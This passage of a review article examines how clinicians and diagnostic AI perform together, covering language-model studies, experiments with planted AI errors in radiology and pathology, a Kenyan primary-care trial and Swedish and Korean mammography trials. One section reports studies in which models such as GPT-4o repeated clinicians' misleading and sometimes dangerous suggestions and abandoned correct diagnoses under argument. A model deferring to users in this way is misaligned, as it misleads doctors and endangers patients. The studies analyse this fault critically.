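| Doctors alone | 36.9% | 0.8% |
| Doctors with RareLens | 56.9% | 10.0% |
| RareLens alone | 78.4% | 21.3% |

The last column makes the differences look larger than they are at any single step. Someone who is right 75% of the time at each of five independent steps will get all five right in 24% of cases, compared with 8% for someone who is right 60% of the time. At the first visit, the doctors closed about half the gap between their own performance and the system's.

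At this first step, doctors corrected about half of their wrong answers after seeing RareLens's, and changed 7% of their right answers to wrong ones. They had committed to an answer before they saw the system's, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case again, as in Everett's second-opinion group. Chen and colleagues suggest that committing first may also have made the doctors reluctant to change their minds, but did not measure this.

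Rare diseases give the AI an unusual advantage, because a doctor may never have seen a patient with the condition. The result is therefore a poor guide to how much doctors would lose by overruling a model on common illnesses.

### How the doctor's input changes the advice

A language model that is given a doctor's opinion may repeat it. In Everett's trial, the AI's standing instructions were to analyze each case before considering the doctor's answers. The preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, describes a check of a sample of cases to see whether the AI had done so. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had the doctor's answers, compared with only 3% when it went first and the doctor reached the diagnoses independently.

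When an AI copies a doctor's error, the doctor can't use the AI to catch it, which undermines the purpose of a second opinion.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, ran simulations with 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first diagnosed a case alone, then saw it again with notes from a simulated clinician. Expert notes listed the correct diagnosis among other possibilities. Misleading notes left it out and recommended steps that an inexperienced clinician might take, some of them dangerous.

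Expert notes increased how often the models' lists included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20 percentage points, while misleading notes reduced it by an average of 5 points. Some of the gain came from models copying the diagnosis from the notes, which is of little use to a doctor who has already thought of it.

The misleading notes affected some models much more than others. GPT-4o lost 30 points, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. Over 20 runs per case, GPT-4o repeated, at least once, 78% of the suggestions that experts had judged potentially fatal. Gemini 3 Pro, on its higher reasoning setting, repeated 11%.

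The simulated clinician also argued with the models. GPT-4o always switched when its diagnosis was wrong and the clinician argued for the right one, but it also switched 97% of the time when its diagnosis was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. So a doctor who persuades GPT-4o learns almost nothing about whether the doctor's own view is correct. Versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering had the opposite fault. They accepted a wrong argument only 6% to 7% of the time, but they accepted a right one only about 27% of the time.

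A doctor can reduce the problem by asking the model for its analysis before sharing an opinion. Telling the model that the doctor is unsure also helped. In the three newer models tested, this restored the rate at which the correct diagnosis appeared after misleading notes, and kept the benefit of expert notes. The exchanges were scripted, so they don't show how often real doctors would mislead a model or follow the resulting advice.

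Patients who consult a model themselves may not know which symptoms matter. Bean and colleagues found that members of the public using a language model did far worse than the model did alone. Lopez and colleagues likewise note that a model may not help lay users identify a condition or decide what care to seek, even when it does well by itself.

### Would newer models close the gap?

Goh's and Everett's trials used GPT-4, which is at least two generations behind the models available in December 2026. Chen and colleagues compared RareLens with models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most recent model in any of these experiments with doctors is GPT-5.4, which doctors used in April 2026 for the NOHARM study. It is also several releases old.

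Current models would probably score higher on these cases, and some resist misleading input better than GPT-4o did. Doctors using them would probably do better too, but might still do worse than the model alone. This happened with GPT-5.4, and Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis found the same on average for people using AI when the AI alone outperformed people alone.

Unlike some other experiments, none of these studies planted errors in the model's advice, so they provide little evidence of how well doctors catch a model's mistakes.

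### Real patients in Kenya

In all of these studies, someone had already gathered the facts and written them down. A clinician with a real patient has to decide what to ask, examine the patient, and choose a treatment that is available.

Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a language model under these conditions. Many of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine. The tool, AI Consult, checks the officers' notes at key points in the visit, such as diagnosis and treatment. Traffic-light colours show how serious a possible problem is, according to Citizen Digital's *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda redesigned an earlier version to avoid tiring clinicians with too many alerts.

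In that first study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors (Shroff, 2025, *Kenya's AI Consult reduces errors in 20000 clinical encounters*). A second trial was needed to check whether fewer errors also meant healthier patients, as one would expect.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results of that trial in June 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and followed 9,691 patients who visited between April and July 2025. The model was GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

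Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the researchers randomised staff rather than patients, so the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another supplied 90 and 585.

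The trial therefore did not show that the tool made patients healthier, but it does not rule out a modest benefit. Failure was so rare that there was little room to improve, and two weeks is too short to capture some benefits. A clinical officer told Michigan Public that the tool had helped her notice a possible heart defect in an infant, whom she referred to a specialist. Treating such a defect early might greatly help the child without changing what happens in the first 14 days.

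Experts who reviewed the written records of 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used AI. But the use of antibiotics and malaria drugs did not clearly improve, and neither did the diagnosis of high blood pressure. Some of the improvement may therefore have been in how officers wrote up their decisions rather than in the decisions themselves.

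Agweyu and colleagues did not test GPT-4o alone on these patients, so the trial can't show whether officers and AI together did better than the AI would have by itself. Experts did review 1,000 red alerts, the most serious warnings, and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. The officers followed it fully in 20%, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officer's response justified in only 28% of cases. They may not have known every reason for a decision, such as a drug being out of stock. Still, it seems likely that the officers often passed over good advice, as the American doctors had done with GPT-5.4.

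## Experiments that give clinicians wrong AI advice

Researchers who want to measure how well clinicians catch an AI's errors need many cases in which the AI is wrong, and ordinary reader studies supply few. If the AI is right 90% of the time, 100 cases contain about ten errors. Some researchers therefore plant errors in the AI's output, and others fill their test sets with cases that a real system got wrong.

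Clinicians can fail to catch an AI's error in two ways. They may act on a false alarm, which psychologists call an error of commission, or they may miss a disease that the AI also missed, which is an error of omission. A radiologist can check a false alarm by looking at the marked spot. Catching a cancer the AI missed is harder, because the radiologist has to search the whole image as carefully as if there were no AI.

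### A simulated AI for mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what appeared to be an AI system. For each one, the simulated AI suggested a category on the BI-RADS scale, which radiologists use to grade how suspicious a mammogram looks. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

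| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but even they chose the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

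The last column gives the catch rate, so these figures can go into the team accuracy formula. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the inexperienced radiologists would score:

0.9 × 0.797 + 0.1 × 0.198 = 0.737

That is about 74%, or 16 points less than they would score by accepting every suggestion. The very experienced radiologists would score about 79%.

These results don't predict what would happen in a clinic, because radiologists might respond differently to an AI that is wrong on 10% of cases instead of 30%, and their answers in the experiment had no consequences. They also had to choose the exact category, so choosing category 5 instead of 4 counted as an error, although both normally lead to a biopsy. Even with the correct category on the screen, they were wrong about a fifth of the time. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*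 describes a similar experiment with trainees that avoids this scoring problem by grouping categories that call for similar care.

The experiment also had no unaided readings, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% is therefore a difference between two sets of mammograms. If the 12 with wrong suggestions were difficult, radiologists would have misjudged some of them without AI.

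### Chest X-rays with and without wrong results

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) did include unaided readings. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. In the last three sessions, the radiologists also saw a result of "normal" or "abnormal" from what they believed was an AI program. The researchers had made 12 of these results wrong: eight false alarms and four missed cancers.

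The wrong results were the same in all three sessions. In one, the researchers said they would delete the AI's results afterwards. In the other two, they said they would keep the results on file, and in one of these, a box also marked the suspicious area on every X-ray that the AI had called abnormal.

| Session | Share of the four AI-missed cancers that radiologists also missed | Share of the eight false alarms that radiologists sent for CT |
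|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI results deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI results kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI results kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Without AI, the radiologists almost always found the four cancers. When the AI wrongly called those X-rays normal, they missed between a fifth and a third. The eight healthy patients were hard to judge even without AI. Unaided radiologists wanted a CT scan for them about half the time, and a false alarm from the AI made this considerably more likely. When the AI was right, the radiologists were more accurate with it than without it.

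Radiologists followed more of the AI's false alarms when they believed its results would be kept on file. They also missed more cancers, but that difference could be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI seems legally safer when its findings are on record. If so, a hospital that keeps the AI's results to hold doctors accountable may also make them more reluctant to overrule it.

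The evidence for this is weak. The researchers analyzed data from only five radiologists, after excluding a sixth who doubted the cover story. With only 40 readings of false alarms per session, the difference between 86.0% and 80.5% is about two readings. The radiologists also faced no real risk of being sued.

The effect on missed cancers has more support. Bernstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Alberdi and colleagues with an older kind of mammography software. When the software failed to mark a cancer, 21% of readers using it reported one, compared with 46% of readers working without it.

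### Where readers look when the AI misses a cancer

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used real errors made by a commercial AI product and tracked readers' eye movements. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and then read them again with AI six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cases in which the AI had missed cancer and another 14 in which it had raised a false alarm.

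On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. But on the AI's false alarms, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

The second result is surprising, but the way the product displays its findings may explain it. It marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100, so many of the false alarms may have had low scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram on which the AI marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked an area for recall without AI, but only two did with it. The readers may have taken the low scores as reassurance.

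With AI, readers' eyes came to rest slightly less often on images with a cancer that the AI had missed (0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without AI). This fits the idea that they searched less thoroughly, though the change is small next to the 32-point fall in sensitivity. Readers may instead have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would also explain the improvement on false alarms. The study had no second unaided round to rule this out.

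In an earlier eye-tracking study of 12 radiologists and 150 screening mammograms, reported by Hall (2025), radiologists spent more time looking at tumours and had a 4% higher AUC when they had AI. Both results make sense if the AI's marks draw attention to flagged areas and away from the rest of the image.

Experience may help readers more when AI raises a false alarm than when it misses disease. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. The experienced screening readers also resisted the AI's false alarms, but more than half the time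 they failed to find the cancers it missed.

### Pathologists under time pressure

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) also used a real AI. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with the AI. Laboratories need this estimate because some genetic tests are unreliable on samples with too few tumour cells. For half of the images in each round, participants had only ten seconds for each. The AI was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on others.

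On average, the estimates were closer to the truth with AI. But a genetic test needs a sample with enough tumour cells, so the researchers also checked whether each estimate fell above or below 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants switched from one side of 25% to the other to agree with the AI. The switch was right 29 times and wrong 38 times.

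The researchers divide 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. The 560 estimates include all those for which the AI was right, so participants did not necessarily catch 93% of its errors. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the line for 140 of the 560, the same 38 changes would be 27% of its errors. Some of these changes might also have happened without AI, since a pathologist who estimates 27% one day could easily estimate 24% two weeks later.

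Participants made these harmful switches equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times each. But with the countdown, their estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a later analysis of the same data, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the final answers depended on the participants' own earlier estimates and on the AI's. Without the countdown, the participants' estimates had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's had 0.41. With it, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48.

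More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a pathologist's confidence in an assisted answer doesn't show that they checked it. The researchers point out that real time pressure usually comes from a long queue of cases rather than a ten-second clock, so people may respond to it differently.

### Wrong advice from a language model

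Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The doctors should have been well prepared for an AI's errors, because all of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

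Doctors who received only unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. Half of the second group's recommendations were unaltered, so the effect on the cases with flawed recommendations was probably about twice these differences.

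Wrong advice from a person may mislead doctors just as easily as wrong advice from an AI. Sánchez describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under either label.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

After the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested showing users how confident the AI is, teaching them how it reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. The experiment tested none of these measures, but other studies have tested some of them.

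#### Explanations

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test of explanations in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The AI predictions came from either a standard model or a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

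| | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 |
| Standard AI with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with explanation | −9.1 |

The explanations should have exposed the bias, because they pointed to parts of the image that had nothing to do with the diagnosis. But they recovered only about two of the 11 lost points, and that gain could be due to chance.

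Smaller studies conflict on whether explaining the AI's predictions helps clinicians. Human-AI Coevolution, a website that summarizes research, describes an experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. When the researchers had the AI give wrong advice, the radiologists showed automation bias in 36.1% of cases without explanations and about 17% with them. But the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* cites a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, in which AI predictions raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7% and explanations added less than one percentage point.

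Explanations might help more when they point to something a clinician can easily check, such as a spot on a mammogram. They can also mislead. Sánchez notes that software usually generates these explanations after making its prediction, and that they only approximate how it reached that prediction.

#### Marked regions

In the chest X-ray experiment, when the AI drew boxes around suspicious areas on the X-rays it flagged, radiologists missed 20.7% of the cancers the AI had missed, compared with 33.0% without boxes. The AI had called the X-rays with these cancers normal, so the boxes can't have pointed to them. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on the flagged X-rays, which left radiologists more attention for the rest. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same 90 X-rays for the fourth time, so practice could also explain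 the improvement. The simulated mammography AI could also display a heat map, but its users still followed most of its wrong suggestions.

#### Stated uncertainty

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about unreliable advice in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating from three other language models, shown with a traffic-light colour. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

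This is the clearest benefit of any remedy tested against planted errors. But people had inserted these errors, which may have made them unusually easy for the three models to spot. If ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, other language models may make the same one and give it a green light.

Manisha Bahl and colleagues presented a similar idea for mammography at the 2026 RSNA meeting. Their system sorts the AI's predictions into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases, and advises radiologists to rely on their own judgment for the uncertain ones. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 95% with this guidance (93% elsewhere in the same article), compared with 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly.

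The results don't show whether radiologists caught more of the AI's errors, although a gain in sensitivity that large would be impressive. The test set was also very unlike ordinary screening. About a third of the mammograms that unaided readers called negative came from patients with cancer, compared with well under 1% in a screening programme. Bahl said larger studies were needed.

#### Judging first

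A clinician who decides before seeing the AI's output has an independent opinion to compare with it. These experiments planted errors in the output, but none compared clinicians who decided first with clinicians who saw the output first.

Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, give some idea of how often people change their minds. Ten trainee radiologists read mammograms unaided. Four weeks later, they saw their own answers alongside the output of a real AI, and they changed the category they had assigned in 9.7% of readings. Of the breasts that experts considered suspicious, the trainees rated 72.0% as suspicious the first time and 82.3% the second. But the study had no comparison group that took a second look without AI. A low rate of change is also ambiguous, because people who stick to their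 first answer will resist good advice as well as bad.

#### Training

The 20-hour course did not make doctors immune to wrong advice. Untrained doctors might have done worse, but that trial could not test this because every doctor in it had taken the course.

### Are planted errors too frequent or too crude?

Sánchez argues that experiments like these show that clinicians are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect would be in practice. The simulated mammography AI was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and almost half the cases in the eye-tracking study contained an AI error.

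But rarer errors may be harder to catch, because clinicians who seldom see an AI fail have less reason to check it. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists were more likely to miss a cancer when cancer was rare, and the same effect could apply to an AI's errors. In an editorial quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system may overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

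None of these experiments varied how often the AI was wrong, so this reply is plausible but untested. Even if it is correct, a lower catch rate doesn't necessarily mean more patients are harmed. If an AI is wrong in 300 of 1,000 cases and the clinician catches 45% of the errors, 165 get through. If it is wrong in only 20 of 1,000 and the clinician catches 10%, 18 get through. Patients are much safer with the second AI, but the clinician adds little to their safety, catching only two errors.

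Researchers may also plant errors where a real system would be unlikely to fail. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists working without AI found nearly all of the cancers that the AI supposedly missed. A real AI would probably miss fainter cancers, some of which radiologists would also miss without AI. Its misses would therefore do less additional harm, but radiologists using it would also catch a smaller share of them.

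The eye-tracking study avoids this criticism because it used genuine errors, and readers found far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they read with AI than without it. So artificial errors alone can't explain the problem, although the size of the effect in a clinic remains unknown.

### Following wrong advice and ignoring good advice

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI too little weight, which seems to contradict these experiments. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes both the tendency to rely on AI too little and the tendency to rely on it too much.

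Much of the apparent contradiction comes from looking only at cases in which the AI is wrong. Poor results on those cases don't prove automation bias, because clinicians don't know in advance which outputs are wrong. Any weight they give the AI will push them towards the wrong answer in those cases, and this is true even of a reader who gives it the ideal weight.

A clinician can also follow wrong advice in one case and ignore good advice in another while giving the AI the same low weight in both. Suppose a radiologist treats any patient whose chance of disease is above 50%, and the AI's flag has a likelihood ratio of 4. The radiologist gives the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own assessment a weight of 0.88, as Agarwal and colleagues estimated.

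| Radiologist's own estimate | After the AI's flag | Ideal reader after the flag |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 55%, treats | 77%, treats |
| 25% | 35%, does not treat | 57%, treats |

If the first patient is healthy, the radiologist has acted on a false alarm, which an experiment with planted errors would count as automation bias. If the second patient has the disease, the radiologist has ignored a correct warning, which is automation neglect.

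Dratsch's radiologists followed some wrong suggestions and rejected some right ones. The AI was right on 28 of the last 40 mammograms, so anyone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced radiologists would have scored about 62%, because they followed most of the wrong suggestions and departed from a fifth of the right ones. The very experienced radiologists would have scored about 71%, barely better than copying. If either group were more sceptical of every suggestion, they would catch more of the AI's errors but also reject more good advice.

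Missed disease may need a separate explanation, because a clinician can overlook it without giving any weight to the AI's output. Agarwal and colleagues asked radiologists to rate the probability of every condition on each X-ray, which made them consider even those to which the AI gave a low probability. Someone reading screening mammograms has no such prompt when the AI marks nothing, and can move on to the next one.

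## Prospective trials in radiology

The best prospective evidence in radiology comes from breast screening, and it is more encouraging than most of the reader experiments.

### The Swedish MASAI trial

The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial ran at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. Only 172 of the women who came for screening opted out, so the participants were close to an ordinary screening population. The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, but the women did not.

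Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the AI-supported workflow operated:

1. The software, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read each examination that scored from 1 to 9. Two radiologists read each one that scored 10, which was 7.2% of the total.
3. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists had instructions to turn these marks on only at the end of their own reading.
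4. The software put an extra flag on about 1% of examinations, those with the highest scores. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.
5. In both groups, a radiologist could send a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

Hernström and colleagues meant the score to bias the radiologists. Evans and colleagues had found that radiologists miss more cancers when they expect few. Hernström's team hoped that a high score would counteract this, and that a low score would make radiologists less inclined to recall healthy women.

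| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
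| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, and the detection rate was 29% higher (confidence interval 9% to 51%). The AI group had only seven more false alarms, and the reading workload fell by 44%.

In an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women, the increase in detection was only about 20% and not quite statistically significant. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the increase grew because the radiologists got used to the AI and learned to trust it. But the figures imply that among the last 26,000 women, the detection rate was about 7.2 per 1,000 with AI and 4.5 without, compared with 6.1 and 5.1 in the earlier analysis. Learning to use the AI can't explain why the rate fell in the group without it, so some of the growth was probably due to chance.

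#### The interval cancers

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The researchers decided in advance to call the AI workflow non-inferior if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with double reading.

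The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit was just inside the margin, so the AI workflow passed. But the interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces them.

Many reports said that AI reduced interval cancers. AusDoc's headline was *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, and a radiologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2026) called the 12% reduction a clinically relevant improvement. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts behind the percentage, 82 with AI and 93 without, a difference of 11 women out of more than 100,000.

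The AI group also had fewer aggressive interval cancers. The largest difference was in "non-luminal A" tumours, which have a worse prognosis than luminal A tumours, with 43 in the AI group and 59 in the other. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive only. A rough confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from about half as many of these tumours in the AI group to 8% more, so even this difference could be due to chance.

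The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant but should be interpreted with care. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found (338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other). Because the women were randomly assigned, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, yet doctors had diagnosed 65 more in the AI group by the end of the two years.

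Screening found 76 extra cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have appeared as interval cancers, there should have been about 76 fewer. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening round, so finding them early might have helped. Others might never have harmed the woman, and finding those is *overdiagnosis*, but both kinds count as successes in the calculation of sensitivity.

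Of the 76 extra cancers found in the AI group, 53 were invasive, and 33 of those were grade I tumours, which tend to grow slowly. But radiologists also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, in the AI group and six in the other group. There was no increase in low-grade *ductal carcinoma in situ*, an early form that often never becomes dangerous. Hernström and colleagues conclude that AI probably helps find cancers that matter, which is reasonable for some of the extra cancers.

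The next screening round should help settle this. If the AI workflow mainly found cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer new cancers in the AI group next time. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said the team plans to study this. Finding out whether fewer women die of breast cancer would take much longer. Sánchez notes that neither mortality nor overdiagnosis was an endpoint of any MASAI analysis.

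#### What the trial compared

MASAI compared two whole workflows. In one, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other, software set the number of readers, showed a risk score, and marked suspicious areas, and the radiologists had an instruction about the highest-scoring cases. The results apply to this second workflow as a whole, and the trial can't show which part of it led radiologists to find more cancers.

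The trial also had no group in which AI decided alone, so it can't show whether radiologists and AI together do better than AI alone. It also had no group in which one unaided radiologist read each mammogram. That group would have shown how many cancers the second reader was finding, and therefore how much of the work a clinic could have saved by dropping the second reader, without buying software.

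The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women to whom the AI gave the extra flag, despite the instruction. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists need to make the final decision. It does show that a hospital could not use this flag, or a score of 10, to recall women automatically. Recalling everyone who scored 10 would have more than tripled the recall rate.

A threshold that suits sorting may not suit recall, and an AI that decided alone could use a higher one. We also can't tell from the 38.9% figure whether the radiologists were right. To calculate their catch rate and false override rate, we would need to know how many of the women they did not recall had cancer.

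The setting limits how far the results apply elsewhere. All the women were in Sweden, where radiologists already recalled few healthy women, and the trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had been reading screening mammograms for more than five years.

### ScreenTrustCAD

The ScreenTrustCAD study, at a Stockholm hospital, provides some of the comparisons that MASAI lacks. Two radiologists and an AI product from the company Lunit each judged the mammograms of 55,581 women. The radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's result. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists held a consensus discussion, in which they could see the AI's findings, to decide whether to recall the woman.

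Every woman had all three readings, so the researchers could work out which cancers each combination would have found. AuntMinnie gives the results:

| Who could send a mammogram to the discussion | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 0% to 9%. The AI alone was also non-inferior to two radiologists and would have reduced recalls by 47%, although radiologists at the consensus discussion still decided which of its flags to act on. The bottom row is 269 by definition, since the study could count only cancers that at least one of the three readers had flagged.

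Adding a radiologist to the AI raised the number of cancers detected from 246 to 261. It also raised recalls by about 80%, to only about 4% below the number for two radiologists. The pair was better than the AI alone only if detecting 15 more cancers justifies the extra recalls.

#### How the discussion treated the AI's flags

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues examined the consensus discussions in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, using data on 54,991 of the women.

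| Who flagged the mammogram | Mammograms | Share recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| One radiologist and AI | 632 | 38.6% | 25.0% |
| All three | 484 | 82.6% | 34.2% |

Discussions of cases flagged by one radiologist led to recall three times as often as discussions of cases flagged by the AI. Yet the women recalled after an AI flag were over six times as likely to have cancer. This looks like automation neglect, with radiologists trusting each other more than the software.

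The figures for AI-only flags don't prove this, however. Radiologists recalled 86 of these 1,886 women, presumably those whose mammograms looked most suspicious on review, so cancer may have been far less common among the 1,800 they didn't recall. In AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge that the AI may have flagged signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. Follow-up for interval cancers would show how many of the rejected flags were correct.

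The cases that both radiologists flagged but the AI did not are more revealing, because most of these women had further tests. Radiologists recalled 360 of them, and nine, or one in 40, had cancer. When the AI had also flagged the woman, about one in three of those recalled had cancer. The lack of an AI flag was strong evidence that a woman was healthy, but radiologists seem to have given it little weight in their discussions. Following the AI in these cases would have spared 351 healthy women a recall but missed nine cancers, so radiologists could reasonably disagree about whether to do it.

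The hospital has since replaced one of its two readers with the AI, according to Imaging Technology News (2024).

### AI-STREAM

Many countries have only one radiologist read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)* (Chang, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary results from a test of AI with single reading in South Korea's national screening programme. Breast radiologists with more than ten years' experience read the mammograms of 24,543 women. They recorded a decision without AI, then decided again after seeing the AI's marks and scores. In a separate simulation, general radiologists, who don't specialise in breast imaging, read the same mammograms.

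| | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Breast radiologists without AI | 123 | 4.48% |
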